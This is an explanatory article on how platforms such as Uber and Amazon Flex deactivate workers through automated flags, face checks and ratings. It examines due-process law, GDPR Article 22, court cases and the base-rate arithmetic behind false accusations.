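# Algorithmic termination and deactivation: how software ends people's work, what safeguards the law requires, and what AI assistants should do when asked

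## What it means for software to end someone's work

Algorithmic termination occurs when software, or a person acting on its output, removes someone from paid work. It happens to Uber drivers, to couriers for Amazon Flex (Amazon's parcel-delivery app) and to employees with ordinary contracts. It mostly raises old questions about evidence and fairness, but software allows more of these decisions to be made, and faster, and can make it hard to find anyone who made them.

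In September 2020 Uber removed a London driver, Abdifatah Abdalla, from its app. Its system had detected attempts to open his account from two devices in places far apart, and Uber accused him of sharing the account, which he denies. Hills (2021), in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, reported that the company cited "evidence indicating fraudulent application activity" but had still not shown him that evidence more than six months later. Uber informed Transport for London, the public body that licenses minicab drivers. On 13 October Transport for London told Abdalla that he was no longer "fit and proper" to hold a licence, so he also lost his work with Uber's competitors Bolt and Kapten.

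In April 2021 London magistrates ordered Transport for London to return Abdalla's licence, and the chairman of the bench concluded that "no investigation has taken place". A court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, had already ordered the company to reinstate Abdalla and five other drivers because their removals were "based solely on automated processing". Uber did not appear, so the court accepted the drivers' union's claim by default. Uber said it had not known about the case and would contest the judgment, and it insists that a human examines every automated decision before it closes an account. The Amsterdam ruling therefore does not establish whether Abdalla shared his account, or whether anyone at Uber looked properly at the evidence.

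### The terms, and why employment status matters

Uber "fired" Abdalla, according to news reports, though in Uber's view he was not legally its employee. A platform is a company that assigns work to people through an app, usually treating them as self-employed. It deactivates a worker when it removes their access to the app, and so to paid work through it, either temporarily or permanently. An employer dismisses an employee by ending their contract of employment. An interim suspension is a temporary block on working while someone examines an accusation.

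The difference between deactivation and dismissal matters because most labour law applies to employees. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (de Jong, Hsieh et al., 2026) reports that gig workers, as independent contractors, forfeit the minimum wage, workers' compensation, health insurance and protection against discrimination. Antitrust law also impedes collective bargaining because it treats them as separate businesses. Of the 236 crowdworkers in the study, 227 believed at least one of five false statements about gig work, one of which was that gig workers have typical labour rights.

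Much litigation is therefore about employment status. In November 2025 New Zealand's Supreme Court upheld a finding that Uber had misclassified four drivers and denied them employment rights, according to Workers First Union's *Payouts on the way for Uber drivers as deal reached* (2026). The union had filed claims for more than 1,600 others, and in August 2026 it agreed with Uber on a process for settling them. By then parliament had changed the law to limit such challenges. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, by contrast, presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise, and it allows only a human being to suspend or fire them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The day before the deadline, three of 27 had done so, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights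 Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026).

Since 2024, Australian law has protected drivers who are not employees from unfair deactivation, without changing their employment status. Dozens have brought claims to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* (Sadler, May 2026) describes a ruling that Uber had to take a driver back because its complaints process fell short of the new protections. Self-employed workers can therefore have procedural rights, but a legislature has to create them, and most legislatures have not done so.

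### The stages of a removal

A removal can be broken into six stages, though companies skip some and change the order of others.

1. Flag. A system marks a worker as suspected of misconduct or poor performance, for instance because of two logins too far apart. A flag on a worker who did nothing wrong is a false positive.
2. Decision. A person or a program settles what follows, which may be nothing, a warning, an interim suspension or a final removal.
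3. Review. Someone checks the flag and the outcome, preferably before the worker loses any income.
4. Notice. The company tells the worker. At its best the notice includes a statement of reasons: a written account of the rule broken, the facts relied on and the evidence for them.
5. Appeal. The worker disputes the decision, inside the company or before an outside body.
6. Remedy. If the worker was right, the company restores the account and may owe money for the time lost.

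Whether reasons come before or after the decision matters to the worker. Privacy International's *Alexandru's story* concerns a British Uber driver with 6,000 trips and a rating of 4.99 out of 5, whom the company warned twice in 2021 about fraudulent activity. He rang to ask what he had done. The agent kept asking him the same question, and eventually told him that he could find out only if Uber suspended him, which was the decision he was trying to prevent. He stopped driving for Uber, which later apologised for wrongly accusing him.

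Some workers get a remedy outside the official appeal process. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) describes several drivers who said Uber had wrongly removed them and who got back on the app after seeking help from the television station's investigative team. This suggests that the official process had not worked for them.

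### How much the software does

Software can play a smaller or larger part in ending someone's work. In the smallest role, it reports a figure, such as an average rating or a count of late deliveries, and a manager works out what, if anything, the figure means. It can also recommend removing a particular worker, which a person then accepts or rejects. In the largest role, it closes the worker's account without any person approving the decision.

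Even simple software can end someone's work. The BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018) made widely known the case of Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer who lost his job for three weeks. A larger company had bought his employer, and his manager, who had been laid off and was working out his time from home, never renewed Diallo's contract in the new computer system. When the contract expired, the system treated him as dismissed. Slashdot's *The Man Who Was Fired By a Machine* (2018) quotes his description of a series of automatic orders, each of which triggered the next when it finished. One disabled his key card, with no way to re-enable it. Another emailed security about recently dismissed employees, and others closed his computer accounts. His managers wanted him to stay but could not stop the process. BusinessCloud reported that he lost three weeks' pay.

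The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* blamed a lack of AI, since the systems had no knowledge with which to recognise a mistake. Perhaps a better system would have queried the expiry, but Diallo's managers had already recognised the mistake and had no way to overrule the machine.

Whether software only recommends ending someone's work or actually ends it depends as much on what people do as on how engineers built the system. Uber says specialist human reviewers always make the final decision about a driver's account, which would mean its software only recommends. Yet in April 2026 the Australian tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider after finding that its staff had not considered his side and had focused on an automated customer rating that had dropped below 85%. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary", as Ittimani (2026) reported in *Uber driver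 Michael was assaulted by passengers*. Human involvement seems to have made little difference in that case. Under the GDPR, the European data protection law, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. A dispute over automated removals led Dutch regulators to fine Uber 825 million euros in August 2026.

### Due process

In law, due process is the procedure owed to a person before or after a serious loss. It has four main parts. Notice means telling people what is about to happen to them, and reasons mean telling them why, in enough detail that they can respond. A hearing lets them respond, in person or sometimes only in writing. An impartial decision is made by someone with no stake in the outcome. However, EBSCO's *Procedural due process* notes that US courts have let an enforcement body that accuses someone also make the initial finding, provided a neutral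 adjudicator can then rehear the whole case.

These rules protect people from mistaken or unjustified losses, as the Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022) explains, but not from all losses. A driver who did lend out his account can still lose it after a perfect procedure. The US Supreme Court has at times added a second purpose, which is to let people defend themselves because that has value even when it cannot change the result.

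The standard American answer to how much procedure is enough comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case that the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire and collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that it had tentatively decided his disability was over, gave its reasons, and offered him time to send more information. He replied in writing, but the agency did not change its decision, and the payments stopped. Eldridge argued that he should have had an evidentiary hearing first, which the Court had required for welfare recipients six years earlier in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

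It refused to extend the rule to him, and told judges to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

The Court reasoned that wrongly stopping disability benefits would probably hurt less than wrongly stopping welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. Most cases depended on routine medical reports, which a live hearing would do little to improve, and hearings for everyone who asked would be expensive. The Court concluded that a hearing after benefits stopped was enough, with full back payment for anyone who won.

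One can read the test as rough arithmetic, with a further step worth requiring if the wrongful losses it would prevent outweigh the burden it imposes. But the Court supplied no numbers, and reasonable people estimate them differently. The trial judge in the same case had thought Eldridge's need for uninterrupted payments was no different from a welfare recipient's.

The case for procedure looks stronger if we apply the test to a driver instead of Eldridge. The driver loses a livelihood, and the facts are often one person's word against another's, which is where a hearing helps most. Eldridge lost his case, but before his payments stopped he had a tentative decision, the reasons for it, access to his file and a chance to reply, while Abdalla had a message telling him that there was evidence.

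The Court has since applied the same balance to government jobs. A public employee with a right to the post must get notice and some opportunity to respond before dismissal, then a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if the employee wins. The Court has accepted less for suspensions, holding in 1997 that a public employer could suspend a police officer without pay or a prior hearing after his arrest on a felony charge, because a prompt hearing afterwards might be enough. Even in government, the right to a hearing depends on an entitlement to the job, so a public university teacher whose one-year contract ran out had no claim to a hearing.

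The constitutional duty to provide due process binds only public bodies, not private companies, and the U.S. Supreme Court reads that limit strictly. *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982) concerned a private school in Massachusetts that drew at least 90% of its budget from public funds. Its director dismissed five teachers the day after they announced that they were forming a union. They sued, claiming among other things that they had been denied due process, and lost because neither the public money nor the heavy regulation made the dismissals acts of the state. The Court noted that statutes on discrimination and union activity do apply to private employers. But a private company in the United States must give a worker notice, reasons or a hearing only if a statute, a contract or a settlement requires it.

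English law differs in its details, but Abdalla faced a similar divide. He could appeal to magistrates against Transport for London, a public body, but to challenge Uber he needed a union willing to sue in Amsterdam.

### Why companies want little friction

Notice periods, required reviews and hearings are forms of procedural friction, steps that deliberately slow a decision so that someone can catch errors. Companies have serious reasons for wanting little of it, and one is scale. Ittimani reports that Uber has only a few hundred local staff in Australia and tens of thousands of drivers. That is roughly a hundred drivers per employee, and most of those employees presumably have work other than reviewing deactivations.

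Fraud is another. Uber checks logins, faces and locations because a shared account can let an unvetted person drive. If the flag is right, that person keeps carrying passengers for as long as deactivation is delayed. Uber would not tell ITV News how often its technology makes errors, Hills wrote, and without that figure nobody outside the company can apply the *Mathews* balancing test.

Passenger safety is the hardest argument to dismiss. In September 2026 an Australian tribunal ordered Uber to reinstate a driver after three passengers in four months had complained that he was speeding and using his phone while driving. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that Uber's records put him at 89 km/h in a 40 km/h zone on one of those trips. He denied the allegations and pointed to a spotless record over 6,000 trips. The commissioner found the raw driving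 data inadequate and said Uber had told the driver too little about the complaints for him to answer them properly. Uber is appealing. Its head of safety, Nicole Ashcroft, said that platforms "must be able to act on legitimate safety reports" and asked the government to amend the law. The drivers' union replied that Uber should invest in "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms".

Ashcroft is surely right that a platform cannot wait for a full hearing before it takes a possibly dangerous driver off the road. American constitutional law likewise lets officials act first to prevent imminent harm to the public and hold the hearing later. But this reasoning supports a fast interim suspension much more strongly than a final removal that nobody has to justify. It also does not answer Uber's objection that the commissioner disregarded the security risks of revealing who had complained.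 A driver who learns enough about a trip to defend himself may well be able to work out who the passenger was.

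## Flagging a worker: signals, thresholds and false accusations

Uber's case against the Australian driver it accused of speeding began with three complaints and a speed reading. Most removals start in a similar way. A company records an event, turns the record into a number or category, compares it with a limit, and flags workers who fall on the wrong side. The event is usually real, and mistakes tend to come later, when the company infers from it that the worker is careless or dishonest.

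### What companies measure

Customer ratings are the simplest signal, and the Uber Eats rider's score had dropped below a threshold of 85%. A low rating may be due to a rude courier, a slow kitchen or a prejudiced customer. Prejudice can affect a worker's record even when nobody leaves a rating. *Delivering Precarity* (Pinto, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, describes a white resident of a gated community in Georgia who would not let in a Black driver wearing an Amazon vest and told her that her "kind" did not belong there. Software that counts completed deliveries would record such an incident only as a missed delivery.

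Lateness and cancellation rates don't rely on anyone's opinion, but they can be accurate and still mislead because they don't show why someone was late or cancelled. Warehouse productivity rates have the same weakness. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other industry stakeholders in India, and found that some of the workers felt powerless against penalties for things such as traffic.

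Companies also search location and device data for signs of fraud. Uber's accusation against Abdalla, the London driver, rested on the inference that logins too far apart for one person to have made them come from two people. If someone logs in to an account from two places 60 km apart within ten minutes, the account holder would have had to travel at 360 km/h, so presumably two people are using the account. But the account holder may instead own two phones and have left one at home, or one of the phones may have reported an old position.

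Amazon collects finer detail about its Flex drivers. Worker Info Exchange, a British data-rights group, obtained some of it for drivers under the GDPR. According to Pinto, the company records how many seconds a driver parks at each address and how closely the driver follows the suggested route, which is officially optional. Amazon (2025) also uses machine learning to detect bots, programs that some drivers use to grab shifts before anyone else can, and it reported that bots were accepting over 98% fewer shifts than a year earlier. That figure does not show how many honest drivers, if any, Amazon mistook for bot users.

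A complaint can lead to a flag without any measurement. Under its drink and drugs policy, Amazon suspends the account of any Flex driver whom it reasonably suspects of working under the influence. It can then end the contract, but is supposed to do so only if it finds that the suspicion was right.

Every numerical signal needs a threshold, and where a company sets it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that, given a flag, the probability that the driver is guilty is *p*. A company that considers only its own costs will remove the driver if

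*p* × (cost of keeping a guilty driver) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of losing an innocent one).

If new drivers are easy to find, a company loses little by removing an innocent one, so it can profit from removing people on weak evidence. The driver's losses don't factor into that decision unless a law or court makes the company account for them.

### Amazon Flex

Former Amazon managers described much the same calculation in Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021). They said the company knew its automated system would make mistakes, but decided that trusting it was cheaper than paying people to investigate mistaken removals, so long as drivers were easy to replace. Four of the 15 Flex drivers Bloomberg interviewed said Amazon had wrongly removed them.

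Amazon gives each driver a "standing" of Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk, based on recent deliveries. Most drivers are in the top two groups, according to Amazon's guide for drivers (2024, updated May 2026). Pinto lists five metrics behind the standing and several ways a driver can fail them without being at fault.

| Metric | What the driver must do | What can go wrong anyway |
|---|---|---|
| On-time arrival | Reach the pickup point within five minutes of the start of the shift | Queues, no parking, faulty GPS |
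| On-time cancellation | Cancel at least 45 minutes before the start | Pinto names nothing |
| Delivery completion | Deliver the parcels assigned for the shift | The customer is out |
| On-time delivery | Meet the deadline on the parcel | Traffic |
| Delivered and received | Get the parcel into the customer's hands | Someone steals it from the doorstep |

Amazon's guide also mentions returned parcels, customer feedback and compliance with the terms of service. Pinto writes that drivers do not know how the company weighs all these factors, or at what point an At Risk driver loses their account.

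Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran, had delivered for Amazon Flex in Phoenix for almost four years, with excellent ratings. In August 2020 Amazon began sending him to apartment complexes before dawn, when the gates were still locked. Amazon's instructions were to leave parcels at the main office, which was also closed. He rang the customer, then driver support, which could not reach the customer either. Around the same time, an Amazon locker would not open when he had parcels to put in it. He spent 30 minutes on the phone to support and took the parcels back to the depot as instructed. His rating fell sharply and took six weeks to recover. On 2 October he woke at 3 a.m. and could not log in. Amazon informed him by email that his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level".

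Amazon removed Neddra Lira on the same day. She was a school-bus driver in Texas who had delivered about 8,000 parcels and relied on Flex after the pandemic closed the schools. She had sometimes queued for an hour at the depot to collect her parcels. When she found a nail in her tyre, she returned the parcels as Amazon asked, but her standing fell from Great to At Risk for abandoning the route. Her standing had long since recovered by 1 October, when Amazon emailed her that she was "one of our best delivery partners". The next day it emailed her that she had violated the terms of service, without explaining how.

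Both drivers had ten days to appeal, and could not work in the meantime. Both appealed and received replies under different first names. On 28 October, both got a final refusal from the same sender, "SYAM". They could then have paid $200 for arbitration, but according to Bloomberg, few drivers do, because they expect to waste the money. Lira lost her car two days after Christmas, and getting it back cost her $2,800.

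Former employees told Bloomberg that the engineers who built the system had tried to allow for traffic jams and inaccessible buildings. But at first the engineers gave drivers too little time to reach the depot, because they had not foreseen that people eager for work would accept shifts at depots too far away. They corrected this only after ratings had plunged across the workforce. Flex drivers deliver about 95% of parcels on time and without trouble, a person familiar with the programme said, and the software looks for patterns in the other 5%. That 5% includes problems caused by locked gates and broken lockers as well as by careless drivers, so a driver whom Amazon keeps sending to the same bad addresses will also show a pattern.

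Failed selfies are another source of complaints. Amazon introduced selfie checks in 2019 to stop unauthorised people from using drivers' accounts, as Biometric Update's *Amazon secures delivery contractor accounts with biometric facial verification* reported. Ars Technica's *Amazon is using algorithms with little human intervention to fire Flex workers* (2021) found many people on drivers' forums who said Amazon had removed them because their selfies did not "meet the requirements for the Amazon Flex program". Some said they had lost weight, shaved or had a haircut, and others said they had taken the picture at night. Nobody checked these stories, and some of these drivers may have shared their accounts. One driver did not believe the official reason. On the previous shift, the depot had been missing some of the driver's assigned parcels, and eleven minutes before the termination email, Amazon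 had sent a reminder to pick up all orders. When a company has several signals and gives only a vague reason, the worker has to guess which one to dispute.

Amazon's spokeswoman called the drivers' claims anecdotal and unrepresentative, and said the company investigates every appeal. Amazon also told The Batch, for its article *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, that human managers review drivers flagged for poor performance and that no algorithm makes the final decision. A former support centre employee told Bloomberg that dozens of seasonal staff with little training had handled the problems of millions of drivers. Both accounts could be true. A manager who looks at the same numbers as the software will probably reach the same conclusion, because the numbers don't record obstacles such as a locked gate.

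Amazon's (2025) deactivation policy took effect on 1 January 2025. It allows the company to remove a driver for a material violation of any of its terms or policies, and lists 19 expectations, one of which is to complete deliveries "to the customers' and Amazon's satisfaction". It does not specify how many late parcels are too many, and it mentions no appeal. Colorado law requires more protection for drivers there, and Amazon's *Colorado’s Protections for Delivery Network Company Drivers Act (PDNCD)* promises them written reasons, 30 days to appeal and an answer within 14 days. Amazon can therefore run such a process, but its general policy does not commit it to one.

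### Pa Edrissa Manjang and the Uber Eats face check

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, started delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the company did not regularly ask him for selfies at first but later stepped up the checks, which used Microsoft's software. He said in The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks* that he often had to send another picture because the software had not recognised him, though his appearance had not changed. In 2021 Uber Eats told him that after "careful consideration" it was removing him because of "continued mismatches".

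He brought a claim in October 2021 for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation, Personnel Today reported. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a disadvantage, so he did not need to show that Uber meant to treat him worse. Uber asked the employment tribunal to strike out the claim or make him pay a deposit to continue. The tribunal refused in May 2022 and largely confirmed its refusal in September 2023. It scheduled a 17-day full hearing for November 2024, but the two sides settled first for an undisclosed sum.

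The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union paid for the case. The regulator's main complaint was that Uber Eats had not told Manjang it was in the process of deactivating him and had given him no effective way to challenge the software. He got his account back and still worked for Uber Eats when the case ended, but the company never fully explained to him how his account was restored, according to EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*.

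The case settled, so no tribunal decided whether the software recognised Black couriers less reliably, or whether Manjang received the "robust human review" that Uber says its checks include. Microsoft had previously admitted that its facial recognition worked less well for people from ethnic minorities, which makes Manjang's explanation plausible but doesn't establish what went wrong with his own photographs.

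### How often face checks reject the right person

A face check compares a new selfie with a stored photograph and scores their similarity. If the score is above a threshold, the person gets in. Many systems also run a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is pointing at a live face rather than a printed picture or a mask. A false rejection occurs when either check rejects the genuine account holder. It becomes a false positive once the company treats it as evidence of account sharing.

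A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. There is pressure to raise it because impostors often resemble the account holder. A brother who borrows a driver's account, for example, is harder to detect than a random stranger. In recent tests by the US Department of Homeland Security, the median system wrongly accepted impostors 11 times as often when they were from the same demographic group as the account holder, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

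False rejections depend heavily on the photograph. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives two ways bad photography alone can make errors differ between groups. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and the camera may not be adjusted for very tall or short people.

With good photographs, the best software makes very few such errors. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports on a 2024 test by the same department. With photographs taken under controlled conditions, the median false rejection rate was highest for Black participants, at 0.35%. With ordinary selfies, it was highest for people aged 31 to 45, at 0.19%. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) describes an evaluation in which US airport scanners matched faces successfully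 over 99% of the time overall and 98% of the time for Black volunteers. The evaluators did not consider the variation between groups significant, but the failure rate for Black volunteers was still at least twice the overall rate. At an airport, an officer is also present to check the passport if the scanner fails.

The choice of vendor can matter much more than these differences between groups. In its latest round, the department tested 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five systems met all its goals, while three rejected over half of genuine users.

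Results get worse when people use their own phones at home. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, had 3,991 people photograph their identity document and their face for five commercial systems. The best system wrongly rejected 10.5% of them and the worst 53.1%. One vendor's system rejected 15.8% of participants overall, but significantly more of the Black participants and those with the darkest skin. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its average, and the best system showed no significant difference between groups. These rates include failures to read the document, so they are better evidence about signing up for an app than about a daily selfie. The study doesn't name the vendors, so drivers can't look up how well the system on their phone performed.

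### Why most flagged workers may be innocent

Even an accurate check can accuse more innocent people than guilty ones if few people are guilty. Suppose 1% of a platform's 50,000 drivers share their accounts, and its check catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 475 drivers who share their accounts and 495 who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
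| Share their account | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Honest | 495 | 49,005 | 49,500 |
| Total | 970 | 49,030 | 50,000 |

Of the 970 flagged drivers, 495 (51%) are innocent. The check wrongly flags only 1% of honest drivers, but honest drivers outnumber cheats 99 to 1, so it flags about as many honest drivers as cheats. A manager who hears the 1% figure may well conclude that a flagged driver is 99% likely to be guilty, when the actual likelihood is about 49%.

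In general, if a share *b* of drivers cheat, the check catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones, then the proportion of flagged drivers who are innocent is

(1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bs*].

The share of flagged drivers who are innocent depends heavily on *b*, the base rate. If 10% of the drivers shared accounts, under 9% of those flagged would be innocent, but if only 0.1% did, the figure would be about 91% with the same software. As a platform reduces fraud, a larger share of its flags will therefore be false unless it also improves the check.

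The check is still useful, because a flagged driver has a 49% chance of being a cheat, compared with 1% for a randomly chosen driver. That is a very good reason to look further, but not to end someone's livelihood. A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the 970, would leave about 451 cheats and five innocent drivers flagged, provided that its errors were independent of the first check's. But if the first check failed because of a driver's cheap camera, another selfie from the same camera would probably fail too. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as a short video call.

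### What happens when the check is repeated

Platforms check people repeatedly. On the labour-law blog OnLabor, Bajgiran, a Harvard law student, quotes a Flex driver who mentioned selfies every three or four days, or about 100 a year. Suppose the invented platform asks for 200 a year, and its improved software now falsely rejects an honest driver in only 0.1% of checks. If the errors are independent, an honest driver's chance of getting through the year without one is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The other 18%, roughly 9,000 of the 49,500 honest drivers, are falsely rejected at least once.

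Real errors are not independent, because a courier who starts work before sunrise with a phone the software handles badly will face the same problem every day. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial liveness checks with 634 volunteers, using three phone models under different conditions. Near-darkness multiplied the odds of a false rejection by about four compared with office lighting. Automatic capture, in which an app takes the picture with no staff to help, roughly doubled the odds. A typical system that rejected 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 5.4% in low light. One product made no errors in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of genuine users with an iPhone 14 and 4% with a Samsung Galaxy S22. Only one of the nine products kept false rejections below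 3% on every phone in every condition.

Suppose the average stays at 0.1% but all the errors fall on 1% of the honest drivers, 495 people, whom the software rejects one time in ten. The platform still produces about 9,900 false rejections a year, but now practically all of those 495 drivers are falsely rejected, about 20 times each, and the other 99% of honest drivers never are.

Many companies would consider it cautious to act only on, for example, the third mismatch in a year. This works very well if errors are independent, because only about 56 honest drivers would reach three, but if errors are concentrated, nearly all 495 would. The rule filters out bad luck but still flags the people whom the software persistently fails to recognise. If a courier like Manjang gets his first mismatch because of how the software handles his face, the tenth adds almost no evidence against him, even though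 "continued mismatches" sound to a manager like a growing case.

### Finding false flags in the data

A company can at least look for this concentration. The plunge in Flex ratings revealed a bad threshold because so many good drivers could hardly have become unreliable at once. Clusters by place are less obvious, but a company with GPS records can find them. If drivers fail far more deliveries at one apartment complex before dawn than the same drivers fail elsewhere, the likely cause is the gate. Comparing the same drivers in different places rules out the possibility that the complex gets worse drivers. Clusters by device are even easier to find because the app can detect the phone's model.

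Disability is harder to see. A driver who walks slowly will take longer at each address, and Amazon records that time in seconds. An employer who knows the reason can allow more time, but Bajgiran points out that this usually starts with a conversation between two people. A worker managed by an app may have nobody to talk to, in which case the company has a record of the slow deliveries but not of the reason for them.

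A platform may not know its workers' skin colour either, but it can still test its software on volunteers, as Fatima and colleagues did. The test has to be large. Their darkest group had 576 participants, and three vendors besides the one that failed came close to the limit for that group without crossing it. A small test may find "no significant difference" only because it had too few participants to detect one.

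Clustered flags may still be correct, because fraud clusters too. One seller of rented accounts might supply a whole neighbourhood. A high rate of reversals on appeal is another warning sign, but a low rate is weak evidence that the flags are accurate if workers don't appeal or if the replies come from a template. The company would learn more by properly investigating a random sample of flagged workers, whether or not they had appealed.

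## Deciding: when a human has really taken part

After a system flags a driver, the company must decide what to do. In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR can make the lawfulness of removing the driver depend on whether a person meaningfully took part in that decision. The article protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, so drivers can rely on it without proving that they are employees.

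### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 applies if three conditions are met: there is a decision about a particular person, it is solely automated, and it has a legal effect on that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Blocking a driver's account is a decision, even if the company means the block to be temporary, but a flag that only puts the driver's name in a manager's queue usually is not, because nothing has happened to the driver yet.

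Most disputes are about the word "solely". European regulators disregard purely symbolic human involvement, because a literal reading would let a company escape the rule by paying someone to click "approve". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), by the legal scholar Metikoš (2023), explains that regulators look for a person with the authority and competence to change the decision.

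Ending a driver's contract has a legal effect, and cutting off someone's main income is clearly significant. Short suspensions are harder to classify. The regulators' guidance treats a prolonged effect as one sign of significance, so an hour's block on a quiet morning might not count, while a week without work probably would. A long run of short suspensions might also be significant, by analogy with a ruling on Uber's pricing system. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023) quotes an Amsterdam court's finding that the system considerably affected drivers because it made "successive decisions, each with financial consequences".

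Under the article's three exceptions, a company may leave a decision entirely to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis for a platform, since drivers who must agree in order to work have not agreed freely. The contract exception looks more promising for a company with tens of thousands of drivers, but regulators read "necessary" narrowly, and automation does not qualify if a less intrusive method would also work. Uber insists that people review its permanent removals, which makes it harder for the company to argue that people could not do the job.

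A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. In these cases a human can become involved after the decision, though a suspended driver earns nothing while waiting. If none of these exceptions applies, a human must take part before the decision takes effect.

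A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, which includes biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. The contract exception is not enough for this data, and the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If a platform's software alone removed a courier like Manjang over mismatched selfies, the platform could not use his contract to justify the removal.

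### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that tells lenders how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

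The Court held in this case, C-634/21, that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused consumers with low scores. The judges wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could then say it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a formula it had never seen. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds companies whether or not anyone invokes it. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

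If a platform buys fraud scores from an outside firm and removes practically every driver who scores above 90, that firm is in much the same position as SCHUFA. A face-recognition vendor that only processes photographs on the platform's instructions probably isn't, because the platform remains responsible.

The gap that worried the Court does not arise when a single company both scores its workers and removes them. But the Court's reasoning still weakens the common defence that a manager could have rejected the score, because that power means little if managers almost never use it. The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". A manager who follows the software nine times out of ten might be deferring to it, or might have examined all ten cases carefully and disagreed with one.

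### The Amsterdam cases

In October 2020 the App Drivers and Couriers Union challenged Uber in Amsterdam for removing three British drivers and one from Lisbon, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had accused them of fraud, in one case because its systems detected irregular trips. Drivers also sued Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, for access to their data.

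The District Court decided all three cases in March 2021. Uber won the main point on the removals. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, the court found that Uber's fraud detection involved meaningful human intervention, so the drivers did not get the extra protections for automated decisions. Uber did have to disclose data about the alleged fraud. In Computer Weekly's article *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, an Uber spokesperson called the ruling "a crucial decision".

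Ola's drivers partly succeeded. According to the App Drivers & Couriers Union's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, the court classified Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, which gave drivers additional rights to challenge them. UK Human Rights Blog reported that the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, knew of no earlier case in which a court had found that workers were subject to automated decision-making. A deduction costs a driver much less than a removal does, so the results against the two companies did not reflect how much their drivers had lost.

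In the March ruling, the court accepted Uber's account of its human reviewers. The same court called Uber's removals solely automated in a default judgment for Abdalla and five others, reported in April 2021, but Uber was absent from that case and nobody presented its account. A Dutch court that hears only one side normally grants the claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded. The absent party can then contest the judgment, as Uber said it would. The appeal that Uber later lost came from the March case, so it neither confirmed nor overturned the order to reinstate Abdalla.

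That appeal ended in April 2023. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber described a two-stage process. Software called ERAF first used dozens of rules to look for many kinds of fraud, and then two members of Uber's operational risk team made the final decision, under protocols that required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. On paper this is a reasonable procedure, with more reviewers than many employers would use.

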